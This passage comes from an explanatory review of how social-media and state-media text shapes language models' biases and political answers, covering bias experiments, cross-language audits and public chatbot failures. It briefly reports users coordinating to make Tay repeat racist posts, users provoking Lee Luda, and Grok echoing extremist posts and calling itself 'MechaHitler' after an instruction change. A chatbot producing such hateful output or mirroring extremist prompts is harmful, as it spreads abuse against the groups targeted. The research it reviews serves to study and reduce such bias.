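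It is harder to say whether the answers represent a group's opinions. Haller and colleagues mostly judged the models by reading their answers, and they summarised some of these in a single word. They summarised the German version's answer as in favour of stricter gun laws, but the full answer is against a total ban and includes the question of why the laws should change now. They counted the answer from the version for old people as a "no", although the full answer begins with "Yes". A single answer is also little evidence of how often the model would repeat it.

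In a test on sentences about different groups, the liberal version surprisingly gave the highest share of negative completions for four of the five racial and gender groups. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that people who discuss discrimination often describe bad things happening to its victims, and the scoring program counts this as a negative view of them.

Haller and colleagues say clearly that their "Germans" are Germans who post on that particular forum. These people write in English on an American website, often for foreigners who are curious about Germany, and other users vote on which answers appear first. The groups also overlap. The women's version answered the gun question as an Australian, because AskWomen has members from many countries. The researchers removed users who had posted in related forums, such as those for liberals and for conservatives,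 but this does not separate nationality from gender within a single forum.

### Early chatbots built on Reddit and Twitter

Before companies had large collections of example answers, researchers often taught chatbots to converse by training them on social media. Forum replies look like turns in a conversation, and there are billions of them.

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, used a classifier to look for offensive language in four popular datasets. It flagged 4.50% of the text from Reddit's politics forum, 3.63% from Twitter, 2.28% from film scripts and 0.13% from a technical support forum. They then trained two chatbots on the Twitter data. When one of them chose its words at random according to their probabilities, the classifier flagged 4.06% of its replies, slightly more than in the tweets. When the same chatbot searched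 for the most probable reply, the classifier flagged only 0.21%. The way a chatbot picks its words can therefore greatly affect how offensive its replies are, even when the model and training data stay the same.

DialoGPT, a widely used research chatbot from Microsoft, learned from 147 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies. Its developers filtered the data using a long list of offensive phrases. In *REDDITBIAS*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) tested the chatbot for remaining bias. They searched Reddit for comments that stereotyped a minority, and human annotators confirmed which ones did. To build the test, the researchers paired each confirmed phrase with a copy that named a dominant group instead. For example, they paired a phrase calling Jews greedy with the same phrase about Christians.

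The small version of DialoGPT showed a statistically significant bias against Jews and Muslims, compared with Christians. It leaned towards the stereotype on gender and slightly away from it on race and sexual orientation, but none of these results was significant. Barikeri and colleagues suggest that the word filter explains this difference. Racist and homophobic comments often contain words that the filter would catch, whereas a religious stereotype can consist of ordinary words that keep appearing together, like "Islam" and "radical". This is plausible, but they did not test a version of DialoGPT trained without the filter. They also did not test a similar model trained on other text, so their results cannot show how much of the religious bias came from Reddit conversations.

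A chatbot can also cause offence by agreeing with an offensive comment. For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads, deliberately including many offensive ones, and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 add a reply to each. Crowd workers marked which comments were offensive and which replies agreed with an earlier comment. The human replies agreed with 41.62% of the offensive comments and 12.89% of the inoffensive ones. An automated analysis of 5 million more threads showed a similar pattern. Both models agreed less often than people did, but they were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

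Baheti and colleagues think this may be because most people who dislike an offensive comment don't reply to it. If so, Reddit's users may be much less sympathetic to such comments than their replies suggest. A model trained on the replies learns nothing from the people who stayed silent. The resulting bias could arise even on a forum whose members perfectly represented the population.

Filtering out bad words does little about this problem. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained an obscene or offensive term from the researchers' list, compared with 66.47% of the offensive replies by Reddit users. Training a model to be polite may not help either. Facebook's Blender chatbot was trained on 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then on 5,000 polite conversations between crowd workers. In a separate test on 250 offensive threads, human judges found 13.6% of Blender's replies offensive,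 compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's. But Blender agreed with the offensive comment more often (26.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% for DialoGPT), often with a friendly opening such as "I know right?"

### Three chatbots in public use

Causes are harder to separate in public chatbots than in experiments, because training data, users' messages and the developer's instructions can all affect what the chatbots write. The mix of these influences differed across three well-known failures.

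Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenage girl, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day after it posted racist messages. The company said it had built Tay from anonymised public data and material written by its staff, including comedians. It blamed the failure on users who had coordinated to exploit a weakness in the system. Some of the worst posts were users' own words, because Tay would repeat a sentence if told to. Henderson and colleagues instead trace the slurs to the content Tay was trained on. The two explanations overlap if Tay also learned from the messages it received, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without Microsoft's data.

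Training data played a larger part in the case of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Its developer, Scatter Lab, launched it in December 2020 and suspended it about three weeks later, after it made hateful remarks about lesbians and other minorities. According to South Korea's privacy regulator, the company had trained it on about 9.4 billion private messages from some 600,000 users of its other apps. To fit the persona, the company had the chatbot pick its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so a hateful reply could be something a real person had once sent to a friend or partner. Some users also contributed by asking leading questions to provoke it. The regulator fined Scatter Lab in 2021 for using people's messages without proper consent.

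Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions from users of the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had been active for 16 hours. The new instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When that post was extremist, Grok's reply tended to be extremist too. By this account, the instructions caused the problem, users' posts supplied much of the content, and the underlying model was not at fault. The last claim is difficult to check because Grok's training data is secret. Instructions can only draw on abilities that a model acquired in training.

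### Limits of the evidence

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used models with between 0.1 and 13 billion weights, and none of those models had gone through the long post-training of a modern chatbot. Fine-tuning is also a rough substitute for pretraining, because the community's text comes last and makes up all or most of the new data, whereas in pretraining it would be a small share of a much larger mixture. Experiments that add text from the forum 4chan during pretraining, or continue training on state media, are closer to how real models are trained on such sources.

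Newer studies have repeated the method on stronger models, but they mostly measure other things. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on six Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image, using at most 10,000 tweets from each. They mixed in 52,000 general instructions so that the models could still do other tasks. They then gave the models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. Answers from the model trained on a pro-anorexia community indicated a high risk of unhealthy behaviour, while answers from those trained on critics of diet culture indicated the lowest risk. A fairly small amount of text can therefore still change a more capable model's answers, at least when the model is trained on it last and the community has strong views.

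*RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect when it fine-tuned IBM's Granite 4.1-3B on Reddit forums related to well-being in cities. The model's replies became much closer in emotional tone to real comments. However, a program that tried to tell which of ten forums a reply imitated scored only 0.26, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.1. The forums cover related subjects, which makes them harder to tell apart than Democrats and Republicans. The study measured style and sentiment, so it does not show whether the model also picked up any forum's prejudices about social groups.

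Current models can also imitate a community without extra training if given a description of it. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested this on 207 Reddit forums. Information about a forum helped Gemini 3.1 Pro match the forum's average attitude much more closely, but most of the improvement disappeared for reactions to individual posts. Fine-tuned models that match a survey on average, as the partisan Twitter models did, could also wrongly predict how a community reacts to a particular event.

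The programs that score answers have trouble with more than words like "poor" and "gay". Henderson and colleagues found that their classifier treated "killing a process", an ordinary phrase for stopping a computer program, as hate speech, and they had to correct this by hand. Baheti and colleagues trained a classifier for offensive Reddit conversations. It scored 0.71 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.49 on replies by DialoGPT. These programs may therefore be least reliable on text written by models, which is what the experiments use them to judge. People also find the task difficult. When the crowd workers judged whether one comment agreed with another, the agreement between workers was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

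Finally, the forums and accounts in these experiments are poor samples of the groups they are named after. The Twitter study counted users as Democrats only if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, which excludes most people who just vote for the party. The Christian and Muslim conversations came from an earlier project on conservative religious forums. The low sentiment towards gay people in the Ummah model, and towards Muslims in the ChristianChat model, may reflect that choice of forums as much as the two religions themselves.

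## How does a skew in the text become a skew in the answers?

A model fine-tuned on one forum's conversations picks up some of that forum's habits. Pretraining is different because it mixes text from a huge number of communities, and most passages have no indication of who wrote them. Even so, the communities that write most about a topic have the most influence on the answers because of how developers train models.

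### Matching the mixture

During pretraining, the model gives every possible next token a probability. It then receives a penalty of −log2(q) bits, where q is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit if q is 50% and 6.6 bits if q is 1%.

Suppose two communities discuss whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Community A writes 80% of the text on this topic and says yes 70% of the time. Community B writes the other 20% and says yes 20% of the time. If nothing in a passage shows who is speaking, the model has to use the same probability of "yes" for everyone. The proportion of "yes" in the text as a whole is

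p(yes) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

With more communities, we still multiply each community's share of the text by the probability that it gives the answer, then add up the results.

The model minimizes its average penalty by matching this mixture. If it gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is −0.6 log2(q) − 0.4 log2(1 − q). This penalty is lowest at q = 0.6, the only point where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q) and the slope of the curve is zero.

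| Probability of "yes" | What it corresponds to | Average penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Community B alone | 1.522 |
| 0.45 | Both communities with equal shares | 1.036 |
| 0.60 | The actual mixture | 0.971 |
| 0.70 | Community A alone | 1.004 |

A model that weighted the two communities equally would predict the text less well, so training pushes it away from 45% and towards 60%.

The shares in this formula are shares of the training text on the topic, after the developer has filtered out some pages and repeated others. They can differ greatly from shares of the population or of the whole corpus. For example, a community that wrote one page in a thousand overall may have written most of the pages about its own history.

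The formula describes an ideal predictor answering a question that comes up often in the text. For rare questions, a real model has to generalise from related passages, and it's much harder to say how much each community contributes to the answer. The formula also applies only to base models, because post-training rewards things besides predicting text.

### Picking the likeliest answer

If a chatbot picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, about 60 of every 100 users in the example will get a "yes". If it always picks the most likely answer, all 100 will. With equal shares, none would, because "no" would be the most likely answer. Always picking the most likely answer therefore turns a 15-point difference in probability into a 100-point difference in what users see.

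The switch happens when community A's share of the text passes 60%, because 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.5. Near that point, a small change in the corpus reverses every answer, while a large change further away may have no visible effect. For example, every user would still get a "yes" if A's share fell from 95% to 65%.

Most chatbots have a setting called temperature that allows something in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1 the example stays at 60% "yes". At T = 0.5 it rises to 69%, and at T = 0.2 to 88%.

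A bias can therefore also look mild or severe depending on how researchers measure it. The log-odds in the example are only 0.41, a slight preference, but if a chatbot always picks the most likely answer, its users will never see the other view. Picking the most likely answer can also hide a minority's bad habits, which may be why the early Twitter chatbot was far less offensive when it searched for the most probable reply.

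### Cues about who is speaking

Most prompts contain some clue about the kind of person who would write them, such as the language, the spelling or a stated identity. A good predictor uses these clues to adjust the weight it gives each community. By Bayes' rule, a community's new weight is its original share multiplied by the probability that it would produce the clue, divided by the sum of these products over all communities.

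Suppose community A writes 10% of its text in one language and community B writes 90% of its text in that language. For a question in that language, multiplying each community's original weight by these percentages gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B. B's weight rises from 20% to 69%, and the probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 35%. If both communities write everything else in a second language, the probability of "yes" in that language is 69%. A chatbot that picks the most likely answer would therefore say no in the first language and yes in the second. The calculation assumes that each community holds the same views in both languages.

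A persona such as "Answer as a member of community B" can work in the same way if similar words usually come before B's real opinions in the training text. This may be why an early version of GPT-3 could imitate Democrats and Republicans without extra training. But outsiders also write phrases like "As a Democrat, I think", often to mock or summarise the other side. A persona may therefore produce A's idea of B instead of what B's members say themselves.

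*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) argued that models gain the ability to infer something hidden from their prompts when the pretraining text is a mixture of different sources. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested how accurately models do this, using artificial sequences for which they could calculate the best possible prediction.

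In the simplest test, each sequence of zeros and ones came from one of two equally common "coins". The first coin produced a one 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time. At the start, the best prediction is a 50% chance of a one. If the first digit is a one, the chance that the next is a one rises to 68%, and if the second digit is also a one, it rises to 76%, because the sequence is more likely to have come from the second coin. A small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, followed the best predictions closely throughout. In a harder test with three families of sequences, Feder and Urbanke found that their larger models were within about 0.005 bits of the best possible prediction after four tokens.

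Real communities are more complicated than coins. Their members disagree, move between forums and quote each other, and nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for human text. When the sequences had structure that wasn't visible in the symbols, the models needed more layers and more training to come close to the ideal prediction. Chatbots may therefore respond more accurately to obvious cues, such as language, than to subtle ones.

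### Stereotypes appear early in pretraining

The mixture formula describes the result of ideal training, but not how soon a real model gets there. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of open models that their developers had saved at different points in training, using StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs. Its most detailed results are for OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3. The table gives the stereotype score on the revised CrowS-Pairs.

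| Subject of the pairs | Before training | After 6.8% of pretraining | End of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 46% | 58% | 60% |
| Gender | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Race or colour | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Socioeconomic status | 47% | 63% | 71% |
| Religion | 21% | 43% | 43% |

Nearly nine tenths of the overall rise came in the first 130,000 of about 1.9 million training steps. Much of it came even earlier. The score had reached 55% by step 10,000 and 58% by step 40,000, about 2% of the way through training. The model had been trained on roughly 270 billion tokens by step 130,000, so the rise was early only relative to the full training run.

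In the first column, the untrained model scored the stereotyped sentence higher in only 21% of the religion pairs, although it had learned nothing about religion. The score is based on a sentence's log-probability divided by its length in bytes, so the low figure probably comes from the wording of the sentences. The figure of 43% after training is therefore poor evidence that the model rejects religious stereotypes. The 22-point increase is better evidence of what the model learned from the text.

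Yahia and colleagues suggest that bias appears early because many stereotypes are also common word pairings, which a model picks up as it learns to produce fluent language. To test this, they measured how strongly the training text links the words in each test item. Their measure, pointwise mutual information or PMI, compares how often two words appear near each other with how common each word is:

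PMI(u, v) = log2 [ (c40(u, v) + 1) × M / ((c(u) + 1) × (c(v) + 1)) ]

Here c(u) and c(v) are the number of times each word appears, and M is the number of words in the sample. c40(u, v) is the number of appearances of u that have v within 40 words on either side. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

One test item says that Italy is known for being full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. The researchers subtract the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy". Suppose "lazy" appears 100,000 times in the sample, including 400 times near "Italy", while "diligent" appears 20,000 times, including 40 times near "Italy". Adjusted for how common each adjective is, "Italy" appears near "lazy" twice as often, so the difference is about 1. A positive difference means the text links the country more closely with the stereotype. The method ignores meaning,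 so a sentence saying people in Italy are not lazy also strengthens the link.

The researchers then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype most on the items with the largest differences. They ranked the items on both measures and calculated the correlation between the rankings, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both tests for OLMo 2 1B and for Pythia 1B, an open research model. Step 2,000 is only about 0.1% of the way through OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. The correlation rose steeply at first and then stayed fairly stable.

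This is better evidence than timing alone, because many abilities improve quickly early in training and their curves will look alike whatever the cause. But a statistically significant correlation can still be weak. With 1,677 pairs in one test and 2,106 items in the other, even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant, so word pairings may explain only a small part of which stereotypes a model prefers.

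Chance also affects a model's bias score. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small Pythia models trained on the same corpus but with different random starting values and document orders. Their overall scores on the revised CrowS-Pairs ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. On the 72 pairs about physical appearance, they ranged from 46% to 65%. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that their training text differs. The researchers examined the effect of training text separately by comparing 25 data recipes.

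### Political text and political answers

Counting word pairs is less useful for politics, because supporters and opponents of a policy often use the same words. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to assess whole documents. The latest version of the study examines the training data of three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, chosen because their data hardly overlaps. The researchers took about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding collections of code and mathematics.

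Two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it got Gemma's label.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
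| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Compared answers | Preference optimisation of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Every dataset had between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The labels followed American party politics. For example, the instructions gave "death tax" as a typical right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one. An equal number of documents from each side also wouldn't necessarily match the balance of opinion in any country.

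Ceron and colleagues checked the classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled. It identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and about four in five of its left or right labels were correct. In a set of 145 documents drawn from training data, it identified 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Since it missed a larger share of left-leaning documents, the true left-to-right ratios may be higher than the table shows.

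Neutral documents are a bigger source of uncertainty. In the news test, the classifier wrongly assigned 14% of neutral articles to a side. The error rate must be much lower in the training data, where most documents have nothing to do with politics. But if the classifier mislabelled even 1% of neutral documents, those errors would make up about 15% of the political documents it found in the Pile and over 40% of those in the preference data. The set of 145 documents contained no neutral ones, so it cannot show how often this happens.

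The researchers also checked which news sites the political documents came from. In Dolma 3, 85% of the documents from outlets with a known leaning came from left-leaning ones. This supports the finding of a leftward skew, although the list of outlets contained 74 on the left and only 20 on the right.

To compare the text with the models' answers, Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. They used GPT-5.4 mini to classify whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The stance of a corpus is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two. In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a stance of +0.54.

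To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They varied the wording of the statements and instructions and collected 2,160 answers to each statement. Across the eight issues, the correlation between the stances in the training data and those of the model averaged 0.88 over seven pairings. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining corpus, and 0.88 for Falcon 2.

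### Does the political text cause the political answers?

A base model starts with random numbers, so almost everything it can produce about politics must come from its training text. It is less clear whether the balance of political documents in that text determines the model's stances, which would let a developer change its answers by changing the balance. The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence of such an effect than it seems.

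Each correlation is calculated from only eight points. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, the correlation is 0.66 and the interval includes zero. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, so they are not independent tests.

The way the issues are named probably raises the correlation too. Support is the left-wing position on four issues, such as "expanded social welfare state", and the right-wing position on the other four, such as "restrictive migration policy". A corpus and a model that both lean left will therefore tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the others, which is enough to produce a high correlation. A stricter test would score all eight issues in the same political direction, to show whether a model leans furthest left on the same issues as its training text.

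The corpora are also very similar to each other. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. A model whose stances correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's must therefore correlate at 0.84 or higher with the Pile's, so Falcon 2 would appear to match the Pile almost as well as its own training data. Because the corpora vary so little, the study cannot show that a different balance of text produces a different model.

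Errors by the stance classifier, GPT-5.4 mini, could affect the result in either direction. On 200 documents labelled by people, 78% of the stances it assigned were correct, and it identified 84% of the stances that people had found. Random mistakes would usually make the correlation look weaker. But GPT-5.4 mini is also a language model. If it shares political leanings with the models in the study and tends to classify unclear documents in line with those leanings, its mistakes would make the correlation look stronger. Ceron and colleagues describe the correlations as "associative rather than causal".

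*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that did change the text. The researchers continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of roughly equal size. News sites and Reddit each supplied one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection. The researchers filtered out text that appeared hateful so that they could study ordinary partisan writing. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, whose two scales each run from −10 to +10.

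Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Because each version began from the same model, the results are good evidence that political text can change a model's stance.

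Feng and colleagues also tried training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for longer, but neither pushed it to the extremes. Most changes were small, which they took as a sign that a model's original leanings are hard to alter. There may be another reason the scores stayed moderate. Under the mixture formula, a model trained on a partisan forum should approach the average of what its members write, and even committed partisans disagree with their own side on some questions.

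In the experiment, as in the fine-tuning studies of single communities, the partisan text came last and was not mixed with other text. In Dolma 3, about 64% of the documents that take a side lean left. The experiment therefore does not show how a model's answers would change if a developer reduced that share to 50% in the full pretraining corpus.

The partisan text also affected how well the RoBERTa versions detected hate speech and false political claims after Feng and colleagues trained them for those tasks. The versions trained on left-leaning text were generally better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text was best at detecting hate speech against White people. The differences were usually only a few percentage points. Accuracy at detecting false claims fell from 88.8% for the original model to 86.0% after training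 on right-leaning Reddit forums. Models were also less likely to catch false claims from outlets that shared the political leaning of their training text.

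## Why do answers about governments change with the language of the question?

ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, ChatGPT said that China does not generally count as one, but in Chinese it said that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'".

The mixture formula predicts differences like this, because the language of a question is a clue to who would have written the text around it. If a government controls the press in a country with its own language, text in that language will contain a lot of praise for the government and little criticism. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that this already affects ChatGPT and Claude. Their evidence is six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries.

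### Chinese state media in the training data

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or other central bodies. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

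They then searched for the same wording in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. A program listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and scored the similarity of the lists from 0 to 1. For example, two documents that each have 100 different runs and share 20 of them score 0.2. The researchers counted any pair scoring 0.2 or higher as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above this cutoff. One thought 86% involved copying, and the other thought 95% did.

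About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, contained matches to state-coordinated text. The share was higher among documents that mention national leaders or political institutions, reaching 24% for one search term. Among documents that mention football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Most of the matching documents included only excerpts of state-coordinated text, often alongside unrelated material.

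Waight and colleagues report that documents matching state media are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this text reached the corpus through other websites.

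Commercial developers might have removed such text before training. To find out, the researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the model could supply the rest. They accepted a completion if fewer than about four in ten characters had to change to match the original.

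The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as large a share as of the ordinary web phrases. The state-coordinated phrases were harder to predict by a standard measure, so the models had probably seen them in training rather than guessed them by luck. This test doesn't show whether the phrases affected any answers about politics.

### Adding state media to a model

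In the third study, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, and a third on general Chinese web pages that did not match the state-coordinated collections. They then fine-tuned each version on the same English instructions. They asked 144 questions about China in Chinese and used GPT-4o to judge whether the new version or the original gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

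After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

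This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text, so it is the best evidence that state media can change a model's answers. The size of the effect may be quite different in commercial models, because the new text here came last in training, as in the fine-tuning experiments on single communities, and the model knew little Chinese, so it had learned from few other sources that could offset the new text.

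The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. English answers changed too, but less. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

### Asking commercial models in two languages

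The researchers first tested this prediction on GPT-3.5. They translated each answer into the other language so nine research assistants could compare the Chinese and English answers without knowing which was which. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

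A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with language models as judges. The table shows the results for questions about China.

| Model | Share of comparisons in which the Chinese answer was more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The difference was bigger in each company's larger model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom.

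The fifth study repeated the test with questions written by real people, taken from WildChat and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In WildChat, half of the Chinese political requests to ChatGPT were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. People may pass the slant on to readers who don't know that a chatbot wrote the text.

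In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China. They chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Hungary and Japan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language differed little from those in English or were slightly less favourable.

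Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people put online, so models might simply be more positive in languages they know less well. To check, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages and did not find the pattern. The original result also held when they used Spanish instead of English for comparison, and it held for three of the four models when they used Chinese.

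The Llama experiment shows that adding state media to a model's training data changes its answers, and the audits show that changing the language of a question changes a commercial model's answers. But neither shows that state media causes commercial models' answers to differ between languages, and the comparison of countries shows only a correlation. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result could have another explanation, but argue that the influence of state media best explains all six results.

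### The same tests on newer models

Companies had retired most of the models in the study by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the researchers repeated several tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports that all nine models tested gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models from different developers rated the answers, so the result depends less on any one judge.

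DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, showed only a small difference between the languages, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of comparisons. The difference was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, describing the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase from official media. A comparison between languages can therefore miss a slant that is the same in both.

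Across countries, Messing, a member of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much a country's own language favours its government. This is very strong, although it includes China as an extra country. The new tests also excluded questions that a model refused to answer in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, this removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so the results for the two models are based on rather different sets of questions.

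Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory. Part of this increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, and that the program now accepted a match anywhere in the reply. These changes matter less for comparisons within a single model, where the completion rate for state-coordinated phrases was still at least as high as for ordinary web text.

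### Does the language matter more than the model?

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared how much a chatbot's political answers depend on the model and how much they depend on the language of the question. The study tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as democracy, immigration and renewable energy.

For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers asked for ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten neutral ones. Other programs converted each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier learned to tell the model's arguments for the position from its arguments against. The researchers then used the classifier to find what they call the neutral point, which is where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. For example, a model's neutral passage on democracy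 might fall halfway between them in one language but close to the supporting arguments in another.

Some of the variation in the neutral point depended on the language, topic or model. The rest came from differences between passages that shared all three.

| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
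| Model | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences between passages with the same language, topic and model | Not included | 88% |

Language therefore explained about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model, but both effects were small compared with the differences between individual passages. Each passage came from a differently worded request, and the passages varied just as much when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice. Rephrasing a question may well change the answer more than translating it.

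The effect of language also depended heavily on the topic. It was largest for democracy and gender and smallest for renewable energy, and no language leaned the same way on every topic. But the models shared much of the pattern. The average of ten models predicted the results of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. This similarity would be unlikely if each company's own rules were the main cause.

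None of the 14 topics names a government, so the choice of model may still matter for questions about one. On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer, according to *Model Audit*. Amayuelas and colleagues did not test a DeepSeek model.

### Could translation explain the difference?

Questions that look equivalent in two languages may still differ. A Chinese word for "leader" or "stability" might sound warmer than the English one, and that might affect the model's answer. Translating the answers for judges to compare could also make them sound more or less positive.

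The judges in the Chinese audits saw each pair of answers in both languages, which limits the second problem. The control questions also help, because bad translation should have distorted answers about subjects other than China too. Particular political terms may still have different connotations in the two languages, and this is harder to rule out.

Amayuelas and colleagues translated 1,770 short phrases to build their requests, though they did not translate any answers. To estimate how much the choice of phrase mattered, they compared neutral requests that used different words with similar meanings, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. Word choice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of language, but it could explain a substantial part. A second,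 independent translation would test this better, but the researchers did not have one.

### Do developers make chatbots cautious about some governments?

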